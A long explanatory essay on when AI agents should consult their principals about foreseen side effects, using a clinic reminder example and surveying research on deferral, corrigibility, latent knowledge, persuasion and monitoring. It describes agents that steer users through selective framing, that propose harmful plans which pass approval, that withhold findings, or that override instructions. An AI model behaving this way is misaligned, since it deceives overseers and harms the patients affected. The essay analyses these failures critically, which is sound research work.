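The AI does better if it runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only when it has code for 2.0. When it asks, the human can infer that the code is for 2.0, and she accepts only if she has 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4, even though the AI now sometimes runs the wrong code. Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best possible pair of strategies.

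But this AI can't communicate. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, she would run the code only when it matched, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues show more generally that an AI that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer to her at no loss. The clinic's agent can describe what it knows in a short message, so in this model it could always leave the decision to the manager. By the same result, if the manager could tell the agent everything that matters to her, it would never need to ask.

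The effects of limited communication are less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the AI one more message to choose from makes it defer far less often.

Better information for the human can also reduce deferral. In a second example, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is either type A, which suits 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which suits 1.1 and 2.0. Running type A has a value of +1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0. The values for type B are −5, +3 and +3. If she sees only the first digit of her version, the best plan is for the AI always to wait for her decision. She accepts only when she sees a 2, and the average value is 1.

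If she sees the full number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1. This is very useful for type B, which is disastrous on 1.0 and good on 1.1, but only if she knows that the code is type B. So the AI runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, and she can again infer the type from whether it asks. The average rises to 4/3, but an AI that used to ask every time now asks half the time.

Garber and colleagues find the same effects even when the human ignores what the AI's question reveals. Giving such a human more information can even make the outcome worse, so an AI that optimizes only for the outcome may prefer to keep her less informed. They don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

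### A question the operator ignores

The clinic's agent has found a problem with what it was about to do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026) models this situation. In the model, the human privately knows what she values, and the AI privately knows how good its proposed action is. The AI either carries out the action or asks, and if it asks, the human either trusts it or steps in.

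Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably topple. The floor operator can't see this. To her, the fast retrieval is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Asking a question lowers the team's payoff by 100.

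On those beliefs, the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 to her. She would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%, so if she takes the robot's question as routine, she will tell it to go ahead. The robot expects this, so it doesn't give up 100 to ask, and the stack comes down. The robot had foreseen the accident, and she would have stopped the retrieval if she had known.

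Suppose instead that she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard. She then learns about the bracket from the question and stops the retrieval. Under this rule, the robot should ask whenever it thinks the chance that she minds the damage is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example it puts the chance at 50%, and the rule improves the average result by 96. Her earlier estimate of how likely a hazard was no longer affects whether the robot should ask.

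If the robot asked before every retrieval, even from sound shelves, she could not tell from its questions which shelves were unsound. She would approve every request, and the team would lose 100 each time for no benefit. An agent that asks permission for every change to the reminder settings has the same problem when it discovers the landlines.

Tong makes the same argument about a coding agent that knows a change will expose a bug its non-technical boss can't see. But in both examples the AI can only make a request, without explaining it. A robot that could say "the bracket has partly collapsed" wouldn't need a prior agreement about what its questions mean, as long as the human read the message and believed it.

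Tong describes two ways the human can learn if she ignores what the robot's question implies. She can watch the results and change her mind after a few stacks topple. Or the robot can keep asking whenever it finds a hazard. She still tells it to go ahead the first time, but she takes the question into account from the next round. This requires an extra question and doesn't prevent the first accident, so it is worthwhile only if the robot thinks she is somewhat more likely to mind. Tong doesn't work out the best combination of the two.

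The 12% threshold applies even to a robot that is sure the stack will fall. If the robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that the operator minds, the best policy for the two of them is for it to say nothing and let the stack fall. That policy takes anyone standing in the aisle into account only as far as the operator cares about them.

In all these models, asking the human is useful only if they may know something the agent doesn't or may decide differently from what the agent expects. An agent that knew the phone system and could predict the manager's decisions well would gain little by asking her. It would ask only about hard cases, which would be correct by its own estimates.

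### Reasons that don't depend on the forecast

The manager is responsible for the clinic's budget and answers to its patients and owners. If the agent correctly predicts that she would approve, the result is the same as if she had approved, but she hasn't decided anything. Someone who can predict a friend's vote with 99% accuracy still isn't allowed to cast it for her. An accurate forecast doesn't give the agent the manager's authority, for much the same reason that imagining someone's agreement isn't the same as getting it.

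A defender of forecasting could account for this by assigning a value v to the manager's being consulted. The agent would then ask whenever v plus the value of her answer exceeded the cost of asking. If v is $10, even an agent that is 99.9% sure of her answer should ask any question that costs less than $10 to ask. But the agent also has to estimate v, and if it becomes confident that she doesn't care about being consulted, the reason to ask disappears again. If she has a right to decide, the agent needs her permission to skip the question, and a prediction that she wouldn't mind isn't permission. She can give up this right for small decisions, and it protects only her, not the 60 patients.

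The agent's forecast may also be wrong in ways it can't detect. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the manager doesn't mind, but managers like her object 10% of the time. If asking her costs the equivalent of $5 a month and the agent thinks her answer is worth $2.20, it doesn't ask, and the clinic loses $17 a month on average compared with asking. If the agent is instead 90% sure when it should be 99% sure, it asks a needless question and the clinic loses $2.80 a month. Overconfidence costs about six times as much here, so an agent that is unsure how good its forecasts are should lean towards asking.

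This argument can weaken if the agent's predictions of its principals' answers keep proving correct, because the agent then has less reason to ask. But confirming that it is right at least 99% of the time takes about 300 correct predictions in a row, and it can check them only by asking. It would have to keep asking in some cases where it already felt sure, including some where each answer seemed almost worthless.

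Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch is useful even for a robot that knows exactly what the human wants, because the human may know a fact the robot doesn't. The clinic's manager might know that the old company is about to close its phone service. The agent can't account for this if the possibility never occurred to it, just as the manager couldn't ask about landlines because she hadn't thought of them.

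### Corrigibility as the only aim

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Agents in the off-switch game are corrigible because they expect the human's correction to lead to a better outcome, so they become less corrigible as they become surer of their own judgment. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the AI's only aim. Such an AI would try to keep its principal able to understand, guide and correct it, and it would do tasks because her instructions are one way she guides it.

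An agent like this would ask even when it was sure of the answer. Potham and Harms want it to seek advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, which they call "beeping for advice", and to volunteer its reasoning, doubts and possible flaws. They give short stories for training a model, each labelled as showing the right behaviour or not. In one labelled as right, an agent told to draw cats starts drawing and mentions that this will probably use up some art supplies, which is a small disclosure of a side effect.

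In another story, the agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door because the owner can easily warm the food later if he wants it warm, but spoiled food can't be made good again. It also tells him, in case he had a reason for leaving the door open. By the same reasoning, the clinic's agent would leave the 60 patients where they are and tell the manager.

In Potham and Harms's next case, the principal tells the agent to throw away everything in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. They count this as wrong, though it looks kinder, because the agent produced a result the principal didn't expect for the sake of something other than the principal's control. An agent that left the 60 patients on the old service and reported the job as finished would make the same mistake.

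Their paper is a research proposal with no experiments, so it doesn't show whether training produces agents that behave like this in unfamiliar situations. Corrigibility may also not need to be the only aim. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels without performing worse. But an agent that accepts every correction can still fail to mention the side effects it foresees.

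The approach has a serious drawback when the principal's aims are bad. *0. CAST*, an overview of the programme, warns that a corrigible AI would still be "extremely vulnerable to misuse". Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms describes such agents as "amoral" and reports that Harms admits the plan is "extremely dangerous" and says slowing AI development would be much wiser, if possible.

### The infertility drug

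In a hypothetical case from the literature, an agent is developing a drug for its principal and finds that the drug causes infertility. It expects the principal to misuse this information, for example by giving the drug to people who don't know what it does. The agent must decide whether to tell him.

If the agent's only aim is to keep its principal informed and in control, it should tell him about the infertility finding. Potham and Harms describe a related case in which an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They call the refusal uncorrigible because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it. An agent that hid the infertility finding to protect strangers would be uncorrigible for the same reason.

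Most people will think something has gone wrong here. The principal's right to decide covers his own budget and perhaps his own body, but not whether other people can have children. Potham and Harms partly accept this, since they also want certified principals, audits, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. With those limits, corrigibility is no longer the only thing that governs what the AI does.

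An agent that withholds the news is also acting on its own forecast. It predicts what the principal would do with the information, decides that the result would be bad, and makes the choice for him. At the clinic, the agent also makes the choice for its principal when it predicts that the manager would approve and doesn't mention the landlines.

Silence may not protect anybody. If the agent says nothing and keeps working, a principal who doesn't know about the problem will give the drug to patients, and they will become infertile. To prevent that, the agent has to stop the project and then either explain why or lie. If its forecast was wrong and the principal is an ordinary drug developer, the agent has also kept the most important safety finding from the person who could warn doctors.

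Telling him also relies on a forecast, since the agent has to predict that the drug causes infertility and that he would want to know. But if the agent tells him and is wrong about the drug, he can have somebody check. If it says nothing and is wrong about what he would want, nobody will find out, because its silence hides the fact that would have exposed the mistake.

Rather than stay silent, the agent would do better to tell him that it has found a serious safety problem, stop work on the drug, and say that it won't help anyone use it on people without their knowledge. If it has strong evidence that he means harm, it can hold back the details and say that it is doing so. He and anyone who reviews the project will then know that there is something to find out.

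With ordinary principals, the temptation to withhold is less dramatic and probably more common. The clinic's agent should tell the manager about the landlines even if it expects her to decide badly. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that she would panic and cancel the whole switch, which would lose the $320. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 72 − 0.1 × 320, or about $33 a month, while moving everyone and saying nothing is worth $50. Silence has the higher expected payoff because the agent expects her to decide badly, which is much the same reason Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician stayed silent. If the agent thinks cancelling would be a mistake, it can say so in the same message.

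## What changes when agents regularly foresee more than their users

The clinic's agent found one side effect that the manager had missed, and she could understand it as soon as she read about it. An agent that reads every record and predicts better than most people will find many more, including some it can't easily explain to her. How soon that becomes normal depends on how well AI systems can predict events, especially the results of their own actions.

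### Forecasting world events

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about real events and compares them with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

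Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024, mostly working alone. Superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Some systems may also be copying prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

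These objections concern whether AI has overtaken the best human forecasters, so they matter less for the clinic's manager, who is not one of them and is busy running the clinic. The top AI forecasting systems are specialised, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. Nobody knows how far the trend will go, since some events may be close to unpredictable. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, from the same blog, gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will end up far ahead of the best people.

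### Forecasting the effects of one's own actions

An agent needs to know what will happen if it does one thing instead of another, which forecasting tournaments don't test. Suppose the clinic's records show that patients who get texts miss fewer appointments than patients who get phone calls. An agent could conclude that texting improves attendance, when the real reason is that patients with mobile phones are younger and less often ill.

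AI systems' forecasting skill has so far only partly carried over to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these questions than at ordinary ones. Its experts expect gradual improvement.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested the skill more directly with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing and play on. It measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary questions but 0.360 after the researchers switched one civilisation's government to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to everything. This was a small pilot, and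 other models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.5.

Programs built to forecast numerical series, such as sales or temperatures, make a similar mistake. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, found that such programs underestimated the response to a change by a factor of two to five on two physical systems with randomly varied controls. Large language models may do better. They were the strongest models in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of what would follow from a change, though they may still have been inaccurate.

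Agents seem to predict computers better than they predict people. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model correctly predicted how a computer would respond to its commands 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after extra training. In the Diplomacy experiments in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, GPT-6 Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5% of the time when it knew every player's orders, but only 7.5% of the time when it knew just its own. A simple baseline, which assumed that the player's own orders succeeded and nobody else moved, scored 7.7%. The scores are low partly because a single misplaced unit counts as a failure, but the drop from knowing every player's orders to knowing only one's own is still large.

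So the clinic agent's estimate of six missed appointments may be far off, but the agent still foresees more than the manager, who would have to look up the phone numbers herself. This gap can cause difficulties even when the agent isn't a superforecaster.

### More effects than anyone can read

Suppose the clinic's agent does fifty tasks a day and foresees 200 effects of each. Of those 10,000 effects, perhaps 25 deserve the manager's attention. If the agent correctly judges whether an effect is important 99% of the time, it will send her nearly all of the 25, along with about 100 trivial ones. At half a minute each, she would spend about an hour a day reading them, and the agent would still miss an important effect about once every four days.

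As agents get better at foresight, the number of side effects they foresee grows beyond 10,000, but the manager has no more time to read about them. The agent can raise its threshold for reporting, but it will then leave out more of the important effects too. The manager can't check its sorting either. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. At that rate, a manager would need months to verify one morning's work. She would also get worse at noticing what matters as the messages piled up, as people do with permission prompts.

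### Effects the user cannot check

The manager can check what the agent says about landlines by calling the new company. But suppose the agent predicts that sending reminders in the morning instead of the evening will cause four more missed appointments a month, based on a faint pattern across thousands of records with no single cause it can point to. She understands the prediction but can't tell whether it is right. Some effects are hard even to describe, much as a Go professional may struggle to explain to a beginner why a natural-looking move is bad.

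She could rely on the agent's track record, as people do with weather forecasts. That works for tournament questions because the event eventually happens or doesn't. But if she heeds the warning and keeps the evening reminders, nobody will learn whether four more patients would have missed their appointments. The clinic can't replay events the way the Freeciv researchers can replay a game. It could switch a random half of its patients off evening reminders and compare the two groups, but a difference this small might take years to distinguish from chance, and the patients in the trial would bear the harm in the meantime.

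### How the question shapes the answer

When the agent does ask, it chooses which facts to mention, in what order and at what length. AI systems have become very good at using such choices to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

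In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When held to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

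These AIs had instructions to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger. A manager deciding about her own clinic may be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for people who knew less), but the manager starts out knowing nothing about the landline problem. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that is little help if the agent moves the patients a minute after she answers.

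An agent can steer her without saying anything false. If the clinic has 3,000 patients, it could write "98% of patients will notice no difference, and you save $400 a month" and mention the missed appointments in the fourth paragraph. It could also open with the 60 people who will stop getting calls. Both messages are accurate, but they would probably get different answers. If its training has rewarded finished tasks, the agent has a reason to prefer the first message. The experiments suggest that a strict length limit would reduce this influence as well as saving her time, though a short message can still mislead by what it leaves out.

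### Plans whose harms the user does not recognise

Developers often train models on people's approval, which can lead an agent to choose plans that look good to the user but aren't. Suppose the agent considers 100 plans for cutting the cost of reminders. Ten of them would harm patients, and the manager would spot the harm in eight of those. She would approve the other 92 plans, two of which are harmful, so if the agent picked one of the 92 at random, it would be harmful only about 2% of the time.

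The agent picks the plan with the biggest saving, and harmful plans often save the most, because the saving comes from the harm. Suppose the user has already rejected a plan to stop sending reminders to the 60 landline patients. Keeping them on the old service saves $320 a month. Posting each of them a monthly letter for a dollar saves $340, and the agent can truthfully report that every patient gets a reminder. But if the letters all go out at the end of the month, many arrive after the appointment. If nobody asks about the posting date, the agent will propose this plan and the user will approve it. This can happen without any intent to deceive her, because training has favoured whatever passes her check. If she forbids one bad plan, the agent tends to propose the most similar one she hasn't forbidden.

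Alignment researchers call the practice of checking doubtful effects with the user "user querying". Their analysis separates effects that might be bad, effects the user considers bad when asked, and effects that really are bad. Asking her protects against the last group only if several things are true:

- the agent's list of effects that might be bad includes the ones that are;
- the list is short enough, or well enough ordered, for her to reach them;
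- the agent can explain what it flagged, and she recognises the harm;
- the agent has not learned to prefer plans that she fails to object to, or to word its questions so that she won't.

If each of the first three conditions held 90% of the time, independently, all three would hold only 73% of the time. The last condition is the most troublesome, because an agent that is good at finding plans will also be good at finding the ones its user misjudges. Even a user who could check a thousand effects would miss a harmful one that the agent ranked 1,001st.

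### Getting a model to report what it knows

If the agent's own predictions include the late letters, someone could try to get that information out of the model by another route. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In the standard example, from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owners train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions about what the AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

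Now a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", passes on what the AI has worked out and answers that the diamond is gone. Another, the "human simulator", has learned to give the answer a person watching the camera would give, and answers that it is safe. Both would have given the same correct answers throughout training, so the owners cannot tell from those answers which one they have. At the clinic, if asked whether every patient gets a reminder, a human simulator would answer yes, based on what the manager sees on her screen.

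There is good evidence that models often contain information their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews experiments on "quirky" models, which researchers trained to give wrong answers in certain situations. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could often still recover the right answer. Bai found that probes could also read the true effect of a change fairly accurately from the internal states of two forecasting programs, although the programs' forecasts left it out.

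Newer methods try to make the model itself do the reporting. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona, with direct access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the main persona leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains the model with evaluators of varying capability. Developers then tell the deployed model that it is answering to an ideal evaluator, hoping it will act on what such an evaluator would see.

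These methods are promising for the landlines, where people can check the answers and use them to train and test the methods. They are much harder to trust for effects that nobody can check. A probe that works on arithmetic and capital cities may track something else when the question is how 60 patients will feel about a letter. Extracting what the model knows also doesn't help if the model never worked out when the letters would arrive.

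### Silence that creates a false belief

An agent's silence can do harm because people draw conclusions from it. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the term "epistemic side effects" for changes in what people know or believe that were not part of the agent's objective. An agent can create a false belief by stating something false, by doing something that others misread, or by changing the world without telling anyone. It can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving an object they will need. Even a true belief can do harm, as when someone hears that the mall is open and goes there without knowing that a disease is spreading inside.

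In the talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) describes a driver whose passenger says to turn right. The driver assumes that the passenger has looked for cyclists, turns, and kills one. The passenger said nothing false, but the driver would have checked the mirror if the passenger had not spoken.

When an agent usually warns its user about problems, she can take its silence as evidence that there are none. Suppose one change in five at the clinic has a serious side effect, and the agent normally mentions 95% of those. When it says nothing, the manager can reasonably put the chance of a hidden problem at about 1%, and she stops looking. If the agent then decides that she would accept the missed appointments and doesn't mention them, she is worse informed than if she had no agent, because without one she might have asked the new company some questions. The better the agent's record,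 the more an omission misleads her.

Other people can be misled too. Imagine that the new service marks every text as "sent", including those to landlines. The receptionist used to phone anyone whose reminder had failed. Now she sees no failures and stops phoning, so patients with landlines get no reminder.

Klassen and colleagues adapted a method for avoiding physical side effects to cover some effects on what people believe. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward of γ · α · E[V(h, s)]. V(h, s) is how well a person will do from the final state s after observing h, E is the average over the robot's guesses about that person, α is the weight the robot gives to her outcome, and γ is a discount factor. Because the person acts on what she has seen, a robot that leaves her with a dangerous false belief lowers its own reward.

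The researchers tested the method in a simulated kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. If the robot takes the short route, it knocks the sign over, and the next person to come in slips. The robot with the extra reward walks round the sign. A robot that assumes the person can see everything knocks it over, since someone who could see the water wouldn't need a sign. The test is very simple, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand. The method also penalises false beliefs only when they lead to worse results for the person, so it allows harmless deception. For an office agent, modelling what the manager and the receptionist believe is much harder, but a language model could at least try to predict what each will conclude from its report.

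### Agreeing to outcomes and limits

If the manager can't approve every effect, she could set limits on the results instead. She might tell the agent to save at least $300 a month on reminders, cause no more than two extra missed appointments, and leave no patient without a working reminder. She would set these limits once, and she could check most of them without understanding how the agent met them. In the landline case, they would have ruled out every plan except the one that keeps the 60 patients on the old service.

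Limits protect the clinic's manager only if the agent can tell which plans will break them. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of Freeciv forecasts in which a model estimated the level that a civilisation's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. On the most distant questions, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. If the clinic's agent made errors of that size and accepted twenty plans a year that it thought had a 10% chance of breaking a limit, the manager would expect two breaches and get about ten. Choosing the plan with the best forecast makes the errors worse. In the Diplomacy experiments, an agent that knew only its own orders used a language model to choose among its possible moves. As the number of options grew, the model's predicted gain rose but the real gain did not.

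Limits, like a threshold for reports, miss harms the user hasn't thought of. An agent could satisfy a limit on missed appointments by cancelling the appointments of patients who tend to forget. Broad measures, such as the number of patients seen or complaints received, catch some such harms, especially if someone other than the agent collects the data. Trying a plan on ten patients for a month would catch more. Neither helps much with a harm that is permanent the first time it happens.

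### A second AI that advises the manager

Another remedy is to give the manager a second AI that reads the first agent's plans and looks for what it left out. The second AI can keep up with the first agent and has no stake in finishing the task. Anthropic's auto mode works similarly and caught far more dangerous commands than human testers, though those commands were easy to recognise as dangerous.

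Two AIs may overlook the same things. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a panel of language models predicted which version of a web page would do better in a real trial, and sixteen of the panel's votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Suppose each of the clinic's two AIs misses 20% of important effects. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same 4%. If their mistakes were as strongly related as the panel's votes, both would miss about 11%, which is still much better than 20%. Adding more AIs doesn't always help, though. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points behind the professionals, while the ten best were almost level with them.

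An adviser from another company, with its own access to the clinic's records, should share fewer of the first agent's blind spots. It should also be required to keep its messages short, because otherwise the manager faces two agents that can argue indefinitely and may side with whichever makes more claims. The adviser can monitor the first agent only through what that agent writes down and does. It would catch the landlines, which are in the records, but finding a prediction that the first agent never recorded would require the methods for extracting knowledge from inside a model.

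### Asking specialists or the people affected

Specialists could recognise harms that the manager doesn't, but this depends on whether they have learned from experience which predictions turn out right. The study of web pages also asked fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such trials to predict 50 results. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. A manager who consulted several of them would have found their strong agreement reassuring, but statistically the fifteen were equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

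A clinic still needs specialists to judge how bad a side effect would be. A doctor who has treated patients after a missed infusion knows how dangerous missing one is, but may have no idea how many people will forget an appointment. The agent's estimate of that number is probably better. It makes sense to be wary of specialists' opinions on how likely an effect is, unless they routinely find out whether they were right.

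The patients know things that neither the agent nor a doctor does, such as whether a daughter reminds them or whether they now have a mobile phone. They can also object for themselves. Phoning all 60 for three minutes each would take the receptionist three hours, and a sample of ten would take half an hour. But no clinic can phone its patients about each of an agent's fifty tasks a day, and patients can't judge effects that nobody can explain to them. Consulting the people affected is worthwhile when an effect is serious, lasting and concentrated on a few people who are easy to reach, but it works badly when an agent's decision takes a few seconds from each of 3,000 people.

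### Doing only what the agent can explain

The strictest remedy limits agents to tasks whose important effects they can explain to the principal. This restricts ordinary office work very little, since an agent can explain the landlines in two sentences. It would rule out the late letters if the explanation had to include when they arrive, and it would stop the agent from moving reminders to the morning because of a pattern it can't explain.

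The manager's feeling that she understands an explanation is poor evidence that it is good enough, since participants in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A better check is whether she can use the explanation to make correct predictions. After reading the agent's message, she could predict which of five patients will get a reminder next week, and the receptionist could ring them afterwards to find out. If she gets two wrong, either she misunderstood the explanation or it was false. The check takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing only for effects that are permanent or fall on third parties.

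The rule also gives up some benefits. An agent might correctly predict, without being able to say why, that reordering appointments would let the clinic see five more patients a week. A rival clinic that let its agent go ahead would see those extra patients, and the pressure to relax the rule would grow as agents improved. If the change is easy to undo and the harms would show up quickly, a short trial is a reasonable exception.

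The rule should restrict the agent's actions but leave it free to report what it expects. An agent that expects four more missed appointments but can't say why should tell the manager both things. She can then leave the reminders as they are, which does little harm if the agent is wrong. An unexplained forecast is a much weaker reason to make a change that could harm patients, because they would suffer from a mistake that nobody at the clinic could foresee.
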